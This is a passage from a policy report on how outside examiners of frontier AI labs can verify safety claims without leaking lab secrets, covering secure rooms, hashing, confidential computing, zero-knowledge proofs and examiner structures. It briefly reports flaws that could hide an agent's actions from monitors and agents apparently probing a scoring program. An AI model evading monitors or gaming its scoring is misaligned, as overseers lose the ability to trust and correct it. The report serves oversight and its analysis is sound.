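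This rule would also stop a lab from avoiding examination by setting an impossible standard, such as insisting on SL5 for every visitor while its own researchers work at SL2 or SL3. Hurel and colleagues recommend that security concerns should not hinder safety-critical evaluations. A lab that demands stricter protection from an examiner than from its own staff should have to show what makes the examiner's copy more dangerous.

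### Would strict security drive away good assessors?

Few people can examine the most advanced AI models well, and many of them could earn more at a lab. Some would refuse a job that restricted their travel, required review of their publications and made them work in a room without phones. American security clearances normally require citizenship, so requiring a clearance would exclude many of the field's foreign researchers. Brundage and colleagues already consider it urgent to have more organisations able to audit AI labs, without a drop in the quality of those organisations.

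Nobody has measured how many assessors such rules would drive away. The experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted disagreed strongly about security measures that reduce productivity, mostly over whether the benefits were worth the loss. They generally agreed that labs needed strong security and that it would slow work down.

Security measures would also weaken the examination in some ways. Compartments make it harder for one assessor to notice that two pieces of evidence contradict each other. Publication reviews, which belong to level 4, could delay or soften a finding that a lab disliked, so the body's own security staff should carry them out and be able to remove only secrets. Assessors also need a protected way to report wrongdoing, which Brass-Gershovich and colleagues include from level 2.

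The body could limit the damage by applying the strictest rules to only a few people. Brundage and colleagues suggest that labs share certain information on site with only part of an auditing team, under a restrictive confidentiality agreement. In a team of 40, perhaps six would accept full vetting and work in the secure rooms. The others could design tests, study released models and question the six about their reasoning without seeing the underlying secrets. A foreign service would then most want to recruit those six, so the body would have to replace them from time to time and keep their names private where it could.

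## Can the body check compliance without keeping the secrets?

An intermediary can use technical methods to check a narrow, numerical promise while learning little more than whether the lab kept it. For broader questions, people still have to read confidential material, but they can usually read it at the lab and leave the files there. The technical methods help least when an investigator doesn't yet know what to look for.

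### Working on the lab's premises and machines

The simplest precaution is to leave the files with the lab that owns them. METR's evaluators do this at Anthropic by working on Anthropic's hardware in its offices, so someone who broke into METR's network might find the evaluators' notes but not the files.

OpenAI tried stricter conditions from 21 July to 11 August 2026, when METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to test its system for monitoring AI agents. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that both researchers had an escort on site and used OpenAI devices that "never left the premises". OpenAI received a 61-page report, while METR and Redwood agreed to publish only a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information, and the two groups could not disclose those redactions on their own, though they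 had done so in some earlier evaluations. The terms protected OpenAI's secrets but made it harder for the public to tell what had been left out.

Apollo Research has better terms for its four months inside OpenAI. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says Apollo will work under "scoped rules of access" but can publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. Mowshowitz quotes one of those limits, which bars Apollo from publishing information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

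Labs could also copy precautions from other industries. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) lists document review rooms, temporary accounts that expire automatically, and a ban on wireless connections for outside devices. None of these needs new technology, but labs need staff to run them, and Charnock and colleagues warn that labs may have few people with the right experience.

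Evaluators still leave with notes and memories. Charnock and colleagues point out that those who review several companies could unintentionally pass on what they know.

METR (2026) tries to limit the risk by restricting who knows what. Staff refer to each unreleased model by an animal codename, such as "playful-panda", and call its developer "playful-panda lab", even when everyone in the conversation knows the real name. Only the researchers on an evaluation can see the model's answers. New employees practise responding to awkward questions in mock interviews. The policy also warns staff not to confirm that METR lacks access to a model, since a few such denials would reveal which models it does have. It also warns them not to bet on public prediction markets about subjects they may have inside knowledge of.

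These habits should prevent many accidental leaks, but they would not stop an employee who decided to sell what they knew. On-site work also requires the evaluators to trust the lab, which chooses what its systems show them and can record every search they make, so it could work out what they suspect before they finish. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, METR has asked developers to allow private interviews with staff, and an escort would make those difficult.

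### Collecting less and deleting sooner

Some notes and evidence have to leave the lab, but the body can decide in advance the minimum it needs. The SEC made that decision late and in stages for its Consolidated Audit Trail, a database of orders and trades across the American stock and options markets. In 2012, the SEC ordered the stock exchanges to build it, after investigators had struggled to reconstruct the "flash crash" of May 2010, when share prices plunged and recovered within minutes. The original plan would have linked trades to customers' names, addresses, dates of birth and Social Security numbers.

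In March 2020 the SEC let the exchanges leave out individuals' social security numbers, full dates of birth and account numbers. Brokers now turn each social security number into a code and report the code instead. The database uses it to create an identifier for the customer, so regulators can still tell when one person trades through several brokers. In February 2025 the SEC also stopped requiring names, addresses and birth years for individuals whose brokers report such a code. If regulators see suspicious trading, they can ask the broker who the customer is.

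A thief could still learn a lot about investors' strategies from the trading records, so the SEC protected people's identities better than their secrets. The SEC also took eight years to make the first change. An AI intermediary should decide what it will collect before labs send anything, because it can't recall a copy that a thief has already made.

An intermediary could use codes in the same way, with the lab keeping the list of which model, method or employee each code stands for. It could also keep a fingerprint of each important file instead of the file itself. A fingerprint, or cryptographic hash, is a short string of characters that a program calculates from a file. Altering the file changes the fingerprint. An evaluator who reads a safety test document at the lab could record the document's fingerprint, write down what the test showed, and leave the document there. If someone disputed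 the finding a year later, the lab would have to produce a file with the same fingerprint.

A thief couldn't reconstruct a long document from its fingerprint, but short, predictable documents need random text added so that nobody can guess their contents. The body would have to trust the lab to keep the original. If the lab destroyed it, the body could prove that a particular file had existed but not what it contained, so contracts should treat a missing file as a breach.

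Deletion also makes it harder for the body to defend old conclusions or notice slow changes. These drawbacks are limited because, as Brundage and colleagues argue, an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks as a lab changes its systems. They want findings to expire automatically when the assumptions behind them no longer hold. The body could delete its working papers on the same schedule, apart from those it needs for a dispute.

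### What arms inspectors do

Arms inspectors have had to check military sites without learning military secrets. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets a member country request a short-notice "challenge inspection" of any site on another member's territory. Under the convention's rules on managed access, the inspected country may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment and log off its computers. It may limit sample analysis to checking for chemicals listed in the convention. It may also ask inspectors to choose a certain number of buildings at random instead of visiting them all.

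If the country withholds full access, however, it must make every reasonable effort to prove in another way that what it is hiding has nothing to do with the suspected violation. A similar rule would suit AI labs. A lab could hide the details of a model's architecture, but it would have to offer other evidence on whatever the examiner wanted to check.

An inspector can detect secret training by checking a small random sample of a lab's computers. Suppose a lab uses 5% of its racks of computers for secret training, and an inspector examines 60 racks chosen at random from a very large number. The chance of missing all the secret ones is 0.95⁶⁰, or about 5%. The inspector therefore has about a 95% chance of finding at least one, provided the lab can't stop the secret work before the inspector arrives.

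Inspectors still know what they have seen, and a thief could take their notes. Managed access has also had little testing in challenge inspections, its most demanding use, because no country is publicly known to have requested one since the convention took effect in 1997. Governments have tested the procedure in exercises, but nobody in those exercises had a real weapon to hide.

Nuclear inspectors face a harder version of the problem, because the radiation from a warhead can reveal its design. An information barrier deals with this by putting a computer between the detector and the inspector. The computer checks the measurement against thresholds both sides have agreed on, such as a minimum amount of plutonium, and shows only a green or red light. The United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency worked on such systems between 1996 and 2002, and Britain and Norway later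 built a prototype together.

The warhead's owner worries that the equipment might secretly record the measurement, while the inspector worries that the light might always be green. The two sides can design simple equipment together, build several copies, and let the inspector pick one to use and another to take apart. The owner keeps the copy that measured the warhead. A green light still confirms only what the two sides agreed to measure, so a lump of the right plutonium could pass without being a working weapon. No treaty yet relies on information barriers to count warheads.

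AI labs would be harder to check in this way. Plutonium emits radiation regardless of what its owner records, but a lab's own software produces its training logs, so the lab could falsify them. An information barrier around false records would protect the secrets but give the wrong answer. Measurements that the lab can't easily fake, such as the number of chips in a building and the electricity they use, would therefore be valuable even though they are less precise.

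### Letting a computer see the evidence

Four methods do something similar with software. Their outputs can be small, but each one requires trust in something different.

| Method | What the body learns | What a thief could take from the body | What the two sides must trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidential computing | The output that both sides agreed on | The output; the evidence too, if the thief defeats the hardware | The chip maker, the program and whoever has the machine |
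| Split computation | The agreed output | One meaningless share of the data | The holders of the shares not to combine them |
| Zero-knowledge proof | That a statement about the lab's records is true | The proof, which reveals nothing else | The mathematics, and that the records are genuine |
| Auditor-in-a-box | A limited answer, perhaps only yes or no | Past answers, and the list of questions | The hardware and the judgement of an AI model |

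**Confidential computing** is the closest to everyday use. A processor keeps a program and its data in a protected area of memory and signs a statement identifying the program that is running. Each side can check that statement before sending anything. Irregular, which wrote a paper on the subject with Anthropic, explains that a model can work on unencrypted data inside the protected area while outsiders see nothing. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* (2025) presents the technique as a way to protect customers' information, but an examiner could use the same hardware.

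Tests in 2024 found that confidential computing on Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, slowed typical language model queries by less than 7%. Its security is less certain. Researchers keep finding flaws in such hardware, and in 2025 several teams showed that people with physical access to a machine could defeat the protection on widely used processors. If the machine is in the lab's own building, the lab is best placed to do that. The machine would be safer in a room that neither side could enter alone.

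**Split computation**, which cryptographers call secure multi-party computation, avoids depending on one machine. Suppose a lab wants to report that it used 62 units of computing power. It picks a random number, say 4,917, and gives it to one organisation, then gives −4,855 to another. Neither number means anything alone, but together they add up to 62. If five labs do the same, each organisation can add up the five numbers it holds, and the two can then publish the industry's total without learning any single lab's figure. (Real systems use a form of arithmetic in which every possible share is equally likely, so that its size gives nothing away.)

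In 2016 and 2017, researchers at Boston University used the method to study pay gaps between men and women at dozens of local employers, none of which had to reveal its payroll. Addition is easy to split between organisations, but more complicated calculations require them to exchange many messages, and analysing a large AI model this way would be prohibitively expensive. The method also fails if the organisations combine their shares, or if one hacker steals the shares from both.

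With **zero-knowledge proofs**, no one outside the lab has to hold the data. The lab first publishes a kind of fingerprint that commits it to a set of records. It then produces a proof that those records have some property, such as a total below 100. Anyone can check the proof, and if the lab changes the records, they no longer match the fingerprint.

Proving facts about a list of numbers is probably practical already. Proving that a lab trained a model as its records describe takes far more computation. Kaizen, a system that cryptographers published in 2024, took about 15 minutes to prove a single training step for a network with 10 million parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up a model. The largest AI models have many thousands of times as many parameters, and training them takes a vast number of steps. Charnock and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that both secure hardware and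 zero-knowledge proofs probably needed to become more efficient on large computations and easier to operate before labs could rely on them at scale.

**The auditor-in-a-box**, proposed in 2026, is for questions that arithmetic alone can't answer. An AI model runs inside a confidential computer, reads one side's private material, and releases only a limited answer. The model is open, meaning anyone can download and test it, so neither side has to trust the other's model. Brundage and colleagues similarly recommend using AI to summarise or analyse material too sensitive to share.

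First, the lab and the examiner write and sign a plan that specifies the data, the code, the exact instructions to the model and the permitted output. Neither side can change the plan without the other's signature. The lab then encrypts its data so that only the protected computer can read it, and the computer runs the plan. If the model wrongly reports a violation, the lab can submit further evidence to the same computer. A permanent public log records each failed appeal, so a lab's repeated attempts to reword its evidence until the model clears it would be visible.

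The developers have built a prototype that carries out sample plans on commercial hardware, but it isn't ready for regular use. The model may be its weakest part. Because the model is open, a dishonest lab can practise on its own copy until it finds wording that reliably tricks the model into a favourable answer, and then hide that wording in its files. A secret model would be harder to practise against, but its maker could design it to report a false violation whenever it found a certain training technique. The report would then reveal to the maker that the lab was using that technique. One suggestion is to use five models from five countries and release only the majority answer.

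Even short answers can leak a lot if the examiner can ask enough questions. If it could ask whether a number was above or below any value it chose, each answer would halve the remaining range, and ten answers would narrow it to about a thousandth of its original size. Seemingly harmless outputs have this problem in practice too. Charnock and colleagues note that outsiders can work out details of a model's size and architecture from the probabilities it attaches to possible next words. Plans therefore need to limit the number of questions as well as the length of each answer.

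### A worked example: did a training run stay under its limit?

Suppose several labs agree that no training run may use more than 10^26 operations (single calculations). One lab declares a run that used 20,000 chips for 90 days. Each chip can perform at most 10^15 operations a second. At that speed, 20,000 chips would perform about 1.6 × 10^26 operations in 90 days (7.8 million seconds), which is over the limit.

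But chips spend much of their time waiting for data. If these ran at 40% of their maximum speed on average, the true total was 6.2 × 10^25, well under the limit. The examiner therefore can't tell whether the lab complied just by counting chips. It also needs the 40% figure, a secret that a rival could use to judge how good the lab's software is.

A second estimate uses the model's size and the amount of text it was trained on. For the main stage of training an ordinary language model, engineers estimate about six operations per parameter for each token, or small piece of text. A model with 500 billion parameters, trained on 20 trillion tokens, would need about 6 × 10^25 operations. The two estimates agree closely, so the declaration looks honest, but the second requires two more numbers that the lab would want to hide.

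A combination of the methods could check the promise without giving the examiner any of the three:

1. The labs agree on what counts as a run. Otherwise a lab could split one large run into two, or leave out reinforcement learning, for which the rule of six operations doesn't work.
2. During training, the computers record each chip's activity every hour, and the lab sends the examiner daily fingerprints of the records. The lab then can't rewrite them at the end.
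3. Examiners visit without warning, pick racks at random, and compare what those machines are doing with the records.
4. After training, the lab loads the full records and the model's details into a confidential computer that runs a program both sides have approved.
5. The program checks the records against the fingerprints, makes both estimates, and confirms that they roughly agree.
6. It releases one of three answers: under the limit, over it, or unclear.
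7. If the answer is "over" or "unclear", the lab can submit more evidence to the confidential computer, and examiners can return to the site.
8. The confidential computer erases the lab's data. The examiner keeps the answer, the approved program, the fingerprints and a short record of its visits.

A thief who later stole the examiner's records would learn whether the lab had kept its promise and roughly what the visitors had seen, but not the model's size, the amount of training data or the efficiency of the chips. The calculation would cost very little, since 20,000 chips produce only about 43 million hourly records in 90 days, which an ordinary computer can add up. Most of the money would go on visits and on equipment whose logs the lab can't falsify.

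The visits matter most because no calculation on the declared records can detect what the lab left out of them. If the lab owns 100,000 chips and accounts perfectly for 20,000, the other 80,000 could be running a larger, undeclared model. Examiners would have to account for all the lab's computing power, including what it rents from other companies.

The program also has to suit the lab's systems. The developers of the auditor-in-a-box warn that even a capable model might misread how a lab's software divides computing power among projects, because the explanation isn't in the files it receives. Somebody who knows the lab's systems must help write the program and will learn some of what the method is supposed to hide. Collecting records straight from the data centre would also be safer than accepting files the lab has prepared, but a direct connection would give the confidential computer access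 to more secrets.

### When the examiner doesn't know the question

A promise to limit compute is unusually easy to check because everyone knows the question in advance. The failures that matter most may be ones nobody has thought to ask about. OpenAI has said it gives its assessors access partly so they can "uncover failures we may not have anticipated", IT Pro reports. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be free to change the scope of their work as problems emerge. A plan that both sides must sign before a computer will run it doesn't let auditors look for unanticipated failures or change scope as they work.

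The investigators of the Hugging Face attack were due to spend two days at OpenAI, but their first set of data had gaps, and the company invited them back twice. A computer programmed to check only whether the agents were after the answers might have correctly reported "no", and nobody would have learned of their interest in the scoring program. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) adds that tests of a finished model could not have caught the problem, because it arose much earlier in development.

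An AI model could in principle search all of a lab's records for anything strange and describe what it found. But an unrestricted description can reveal secrets, so the more useful the answer, the less the method protects them. AI models also make mistakes that a person may not be able to spot without seeing the evidence. The Hugging Face investigators often found their AI agents unreliable, but they could check the records themselves.

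Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes a compromise in which a lab makes specific claims about safety and evaluators try to verify or disprove them. Both sides would then know what evidence they need, and some claims might be narrow enough to check automatically. But a lab that writes its own claims can avoid subjects where it expects to fail, so evaluators should be able to add claims and look for evidence against them in places the lab hasn't suggested.

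In the auditor-in-a-box proposal, people do the open-ended work. An evaluator spends time inside the lab, with access to its data and some of its code, and works out which questions are worth asking. The evaluator then turns a question into an automatic check that might release one yes-or-no answer a week. Later the evaluator returns to make sure the check still covers the systems the lab actually uses, and to look for new questions.

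Having evaluators visit periodically would reduce the time during which a stolen login or a dishonest evaluator could expose the lab. Six evaluators working there all year have 312 person-weeks of access, while the same six making two three-week visits have 36. But visiting evaluators would miss a lot between visits, including the casual conversations with staff that critics of OpenAI's programme consider important. A lab that is changing quickly may need evaluators there all the time, even if automatic checks handle the routine questions.

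Labs could also offer automatic checks as a substitute for letting examiners in. That would be reasonable for a compute limit, provided examiners could still inspect the data centres, but not for a question such as whether a model is deceiving its developers, because nobody yet knows how to turn that into a program both sides could sign. Brundage and colleagues recommend that governments, philanthropists and labs pay for research and early trials to make the highest levels of assurance feasible. Until that work succeeds, a lab that refuses to admit examiners should have to show that they can answer their question using its automatic check.

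## Is one body safer than several?

Dividing outside examination among several bodies makes it far less likely that every lab loses secrets in the same year. But it doesn't reduce the total expected loss, and it increases that loss if the smaller bodies have weaker defences. One body whose teams are properly sealed off from one another would keep most of the advantages of both arrangements, as long as no administrator, owner or supplier can bypass the separation.

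### Four structures in the risk model

Five labs could share one body, have one each, rotate among several bodies every year, or share one body whose teams can't open each other's files. The earlier risk model can be used to compare these structures, with the same illustrative numbers. Each lab and each body has a 10% chance of a break-in each year, and a body holds a fifth of the secrets of each lab it examines.

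If each lab has its own body, each lab's examiner still has a 10% chance of losing that lab's files, so the expected yearly loss stays at 0.59 of a lab's secrets. But the chance that all five labs lose something in the same year falls from one in ten with a single shared body to about one in 4,000, because no single break-in is enough. Each lab has a 19% chance of losing something, either directly or through its examiner, and 0.19⁵ is about 0.00025.

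In exchange, the chance that at least one body suffers a breach in a given year rises from 10% to 41%. Each breach would affect only one lab, but the public might see the scheme as insecure, and a lab that wanted to leave would have an excuse more often.

Smaller bodies may also be easier to break into. If each has a 20% yearly risk, the expected loss rises to 0.68. Five separate bodies would still be less likely than one shared body to cause a loss at all five labs, unless the yearly risk for each reached about 59%.

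Rotation has a good record of keeping examiners independent, and a new examiner may notice what the last one missed. American law makes the lead partner on a listed company's audit step down after five years, and EU law generally makes such companies change audit firms after ten. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs points out that large banks get rotating teams of examiners, whereas Anthropic has six evaluators from METR.

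But rotation spreads each lab's secrets across several bodies. If five bodies move to a different lab every year and keep their old files, each has files from all five labs by the fifth year. A thief who breaks into any one body then gets something from every lab. The chance of that is 41% a year, and the expected loss is 0.87, if the bodies collect similar material and old files keep their value. If each body deletes a lab's files when it leaves, the figures are the same as for separate bodies, although its staff still remember what they read.

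A single body divided into sealed teams, one per lab, falls between one undivided body and five separate ones. Suppose each team has an 8% yearly chance of losing its own lab's files, and there is a 2% chance that someone breaches all the teams at once, perhaps with an administrator's account. Each lab still has about a 10% chance of losing files through its examiner, but the chance that all five do falls to 2%. Nearly all of that 2% comes from the systems the teams share, so the body should protect those first.

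| Structure | Expected yearly loss | Chance that all five labs lose something | Chance of a breach at any body or team |
|---|---|---|---|
| One shared body | 0.59 | 10% | 10% |
| Five separate bodies, equally secure | 0.59 | 0.025% | 41% |
| Five separate bodies, weaker | 0.68 | 0.17% | 67% |
| Five rotating bodies that delete old files | 0.59 | 0.025% | 41% |
| Five rotating bodies that keep old files, in the fifth year | 0.87 | 41% | 41% |
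| One body with sealed teams | 0.59 | 2% | 35% |

The figures for separate bodies assume that they have nothing important in common. If all five used the same cloud company or file-transfer program, and a flaw in it exposed them all once in 50 years, the chance of a loss at every lab would be about 2% a year. Five bodies would then be no safer on that measure than one body with sealed teams. The attacks on MOVEit and LiteLLM show that organisations with no other connection can share such a flaw.

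Separate bodies are less attractive targets, however. A body with a fifth of one lab's secrets is a better target than the lab only if breaking into it takes less than a fifth of the effort. A small examiner can therefore have weaker defences than one that serves all five labs, but it still needs reasonably good ones.

### What a single body does better

A single body can afford more protection because its clients share the cost. Keeping one security analyst on duty at all times takes five analysts, so five separate bodies would need 25. In the earlier example of security spending, $9 million cut the chance of a successful attack by 90%. Five bodies with $1.8 million each would cut it by only 64%, making each about 3.6 times as likely to suffer a breach as the single body. If the single body's yearly risk was 10%, each of the five would face a 36% risk, and the expected loss would rise to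 0.82. This probably overstates the difference, because attackers might not try as hard for a smaller prize.

A single body can also apply one standard to everyone. In February and March 2026, METR assessed Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI by the same process within the same four weeks. If each company had hired a different examiner, readers could not have known whether differences in the results came from the companies or the examiners.

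Terms already vary widely between examiners, even at one lab. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) points out that OpenAI gives its four assessors very different amounts of time and access, and in many cases approves each member of their teams. OpenAI has also acknowledged that METR's assessment will be narrower than the one METR proposed in October. The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI, but these criticisms rest largely on what OpenAI and the assessors have published. Approving each team member is a reasonable check for spies, but it also lets a lab reject a difficult examiner.

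Competition between examiners would probably improve security, since labs can inspect an examiner's security before sending it any files. But it could also weaken the examinations. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost". A lab with several bodies to choose from could replace one that was too critical. It would have less power over a body that every other lab also used.

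OpenAI prefers several examiners and says it wants a "healthy assessment ecosystem with diverse expertise and approaches", according to IT Pro. That is convenient for a company that would rather not answer to one powerful examiner, but there is also a good argument for it. Irregular used the same faulty test on four labs' models, and a second examiner with its own test might not have made the same mistake.

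Several bodies could still compare labs if each sent a short report to a small central office. Suppose the office held a fiftieth of each lab's secrets and had a 10% yearly risk of being breached. The total expected loss would rise only from 0.59 to about 0.60. All five labs would again have about a 10% chance of losing something in the same year, but a breach at the office would expose the equivalent of a tenth of one lab's secrets in total, compared with a whole lab's worth for a breach at the single body. The office would also need authority over the examiners' methods, or it would be comparing results from different tests.

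### Rules on whom evaluators may work for

The labs have discussed barring embedded evaluators from working at two labs at once, to stop them from carrying secrets to rivals. Whether the ban would cover individuals or whole organisations matters a great deal, but Reuters does not specify which.

Banning organisations from examining more than one lab would give each lab its own examiner, as in the model's second structure. METR does not seem to be under such a ban, as it has agreements with both Anthropic and OpenAI. Between 20 October and 5 November, METR published two reviews of Anthropic's August risk report and an account of its attack tests on OpenAI's monitoring system.

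A strict ban would therefore force METR to give up one of its two most important sources of evidence, and few other organisations could take over the work. Anthropic requires new evaluators, but not METR, to get its approval before publishing, which will also tend to concentrate the work in a few bodies even if nobody plans it.

A ban on individuals working at two labs at once would be much less burdensome. The six METR employees at Anthropic would not also work at OpenAI, and METR would send other people there. This helps only if the two groups don't discuss their work with each other. Boero reports that METR's team at Anthropic is separated from the rest of its staff.

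Neither version would stop an evaluator from finishing at one lab on Friday and starting at another on Monday. A cooling-off period would, but the measures Reuters described do not include one. One model is the American rule that bars a bank's senior examiner from working for that bank for a year after leaving the government. A similar rule would have kept Brian Sweet from going straight from the audit regulator to KPMG.

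Making evaluators wait a year before joining a lab would protect some AI secrets better than others. Release plans and test questions for the next model would probably be out of date after a year, but a training recipe might still be current, and an evaluator could still remember it. California, where METR and most of the leading American labs are based, generally voids contracts that stop people from taking a new job, so a binding rule might require legislation. The rule could also put off recruits who hope to work at a lab later. The fairest version would apply only to evaluators who had seen the most sensitive material, with pay while they waited.

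Lab employees already observe some outside evaluators. The Straits Times reports that the METR and Redwood researchers whom OpenAI escorted in the summer of 2026 still found several new vulnerabilities, including one that could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions from the monitors, so an escort doesn't make serious work impossible. But an escort would do more harm in an investigation of whether managers had ignored a warning than in that review of a technical system. An escort also can't see what an evaluator memorises. Recording evaluators' computer sessions would catch copying just as well, and an independent person could keep the recordings so that the lab didn't learn what the evaluators suspected.

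OpenAI has also said that labs and assessors should disclose their methods and conflicts of interest, according to Reuters. Disclosure helps readers judge a report, but it does little to protect secrets. PwC's clients and the Australian government could both have known that the firm advised the other side, but that did not stop the leak. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* goes beyond disclosure. The organisation refuses payment that depends on its findings, as well as investments and miscellaneous grants from the companies it evaluates. It also keeps anyone with a financial interest in a company out of that company's evaluation.

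Rules for individual evaluators would not help if a lab bought the organisation that employs them. Mowshowitz relays a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire, one of its four assessors, for more than $5 billion, and that Goodfire turned it down. If an examiner that served several labs accepted such an offer, the buyer could gain access to its rivals' files and hire the people who had read them. Each lab's contract should therefore require the examiner to return or destroy that lab's files before any sale.

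### How well can one body seal its teams?

METR shows that a small organisation can take extensive precautions to protect secrets. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality, from public to material that only one project's staff may see. METR restricts who can see a model's answers and, for each evaluation, makes a secret copy of its testing code that only the people on that evaluation can open. It keeps a log of slips and near-misses and reviews what went wrong in each.

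These measures would make it harder for a thief who took over one researcher's account to reach other labs' material. They also help prevent accidents, which METR gives as the main purpose of its confidentiality policy. But the teams still share a central login service, and METR manages the membership of its message channels centrally. An intruder who gained control of those systems might be able to join any team, much as the OCC's intruder read about 100 mailboxes through one account. METR reduces this risk by giving administrators separate, better-protected accounts and by encrypting some sensitive files so that only approved devices can open them.

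METR's security controls have contributed to a SOC 2 Type I certification. In a Type I review, an outside auditor judges whether an organisation's controls are properly designed at one point in time, but not whether they work over the following months. A body could test the barriers between its teams by hiring attackers, giving them one team's login, and seeing whether they could reach another team's files. If they succeeded, the body should count as a single target until it fixed the problem.

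### Should the most sensitive work go to a public body?

*Public vs Private Bodies*, by Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, compares auditing in nine industry cases, mostly American. Governments did more of the auditing themselves where the risks were severe or uncertain, checks were expensive and the information was sensitive. Nuclear cybersecurity and aircraft safety were the clearest examples. Private firms did most of the auditing for radio devices and company accounts, where there is much more to check and a mistake does less harm.

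On that basis, Stein and colleagues recommend that public bodies take a direct part in examinations that cover critical risks, such as those to national security, and require more access than an ordinary user has. Private auditors under public supervision could handle simpler tests and most reviews of a lab's management and security. A public body can get security clearances for its staff, and its legal right to information means it doesn't depend on a lab to invite it back. An auditor that the lab selects may be lenient to get chosen again.

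The comparison shows how governments divide the work, but it doesn't show which arrangement is safest, and Stein and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure effectiveness directly. They leave most security reviews, except some sensitive ones, to private auditors because other industries already have such auditors. That choice is questionable if the main concern is espionage, because a list of a lab's unfixed weaknesses should be held by whichever body has the best defences.

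The safer body won't always be the public one, as the breaches at the OCC and the EMA showed. A large staff also adds risk. Stein and colleagues estimate that a public body in the United States or the EU might need hundreds of employees for AI auditing. If each person who can open the files has a one in 1,000 chance of leaking them in a given year, the yearly chance of a leak is about 4% with 40 such people and about 26% with 300. A public body would therefore need sealed teams at least as much as METR does.

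A government could also appoint outside experts, pay them itself, and have them work in its own secure rooms. Stein and colleagues suggest combining officials and appointed experts with senior people from the lab, and keeping a pool of accredited specialists for busy periods. This arrangement would suit white-box tests for weapons risks, where the government may already hold classified information that the examiners need. It would be a poor fit for an inquiry into whether a lab had misled the government, because the lab's own people should not help judge that.

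The security argument for a public body is strongest for work that needs the deepest access to models or involves the most dangerous test material, which is a small part of the total. Giving that body all the work would create the single large target that separate bodies avoid. One national body also could not serve both American and Chinese labs. If both countries wanted public examination, they would need at least two bodies, which could exchange conclusions but probably not the underlying files.

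## What do law and contract require, and who bears the cost of a breach?

EU law requires the authorities that receive AI labs' secrets to protect them, while American laws and bills mostly leave an examiner's security to its contracts with the labs. If an examiner loses the secrets, the labs bear nearly all the cost, because no examiner could pay what the secrets are worth. Stricter confidentiality rules would reduce the risk but would also give a lab more ways to stop people talking about dangers.

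### Legal duties to protect the labs' material

Article 78 of the EU's AI Act requires the European Commission, national authorities and anyone else who helps apply the law to keep trade secrets, including source code, confidential. Authorities may request only the data they strictly need. They must have "adequate and effective" cybersecurity and delete the data once they no longer need it. These duties cover the AI Office, which can appoint independent experts to evaluate models on its behalf.

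Article 78 doesn't define adequate security or set a deadline for telling a lab about a breach. Its security and deletion duties apply to authorities, so an outside expert has only the general duty of confidentiality unless the terms of appointment add more. For evaluators that labs hire themselves, the EU's voluntary code of practice calls for appropriate information-security protocols but doesn't specify a level of protection.

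American states have paid more attention to auditors' independence. SB 315, which the Illinois legislature passed in May 2026, requires the largest developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* explains that the auditor may have no financial interest in the developer beyond its fee, which can't depend on the result. Independence rules are valuable, but they don't make an auditor's computers harder to break into. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) lists further rules on access, reporting, retention and publication.

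New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, requires the largest developers to report serious safety incidents to the state within 72 hours. It doesn't require an outside audit, so it has no security rule for auditors. Two California bills from 2025 deal with examiners directly. SB 813 would let the state approve private bodies to certify AI models. Its original text requires those bodies to keep documents about their work for ten years but does not appear to set a security standard for them. AB 1405 would create a public register of AI auditors, but a lab could not use it to check whether an auditor's network was secure.

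The White House Accord of September 2026 is voluntary and one page long. Independent evaluation is one of its four safety measures, but Reuters reports that the accord doesn't specify how the reviews should work. It therefore leaves open how reviewers should protect what they learn.

### The FRONTIER Act

The most detailed American proposal, the House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), would require large developers to have an outside auditor check every year that they follow their own safety plans. The very largest would also have to hire an independent verification organisation, licensed by the Commerce Department, to report at least every six months on whether their safeguards were good enough.

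A developer could forbid the annual auditor from taking notes or copying files, and require it to work on the premises. Restrictions on a licensed verifier would have to be reasonable and narrowly tailored to protect secrets, and the verifier would have to describe in its report any restriction that significantly limited its work.

But each verifier would also have to keep its unredacted reports and their supporting material for at least five years. A verifier with five clients and two reports a year on each would eventually hold at least 50 full reports. This archive would be useful evidence if a model later caused harm, but also very attractive to a spy. The bill would also require developers to keep the same material for the same period, so it could let verifiers keep only digital fingerprints of the supporting files.

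The bill's provisions on audits and licensing set no security standard for a verifier's own systems and don't require the verifier to report a breach. The Commerce Department could add both requirements when writing the licensing rules. The bill specifically requires those rules to include security measures only for submitting and processing reports and other sensitive information.

Developers would have 72 hours to report a theft of model weights once they had good reason to believe it had happened. That deadline wouldn't help if someone stole the weights from a verifier that didn't disclose the theft. The theft of a training recipe wouldn't count as a "critical safety incident", even though an examiner is more likely to hold recipes than weights.

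The bill is still a long way from becoming law. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows that it was introduced on 23 July, with sponsors from both parties, and referred to the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Its lead sponsor, Jay Obernolte, hoped for a hearing in November, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). *Energy and Commerce Committee Faces New Direction After Midterm Elections* (Keith, 2026) reports that Democrats will take over the committee in January. If Congress hasn't passed the bill by then, it lapses and its supporters have to reintroduce it.

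### How European finance regulates shared suppliers

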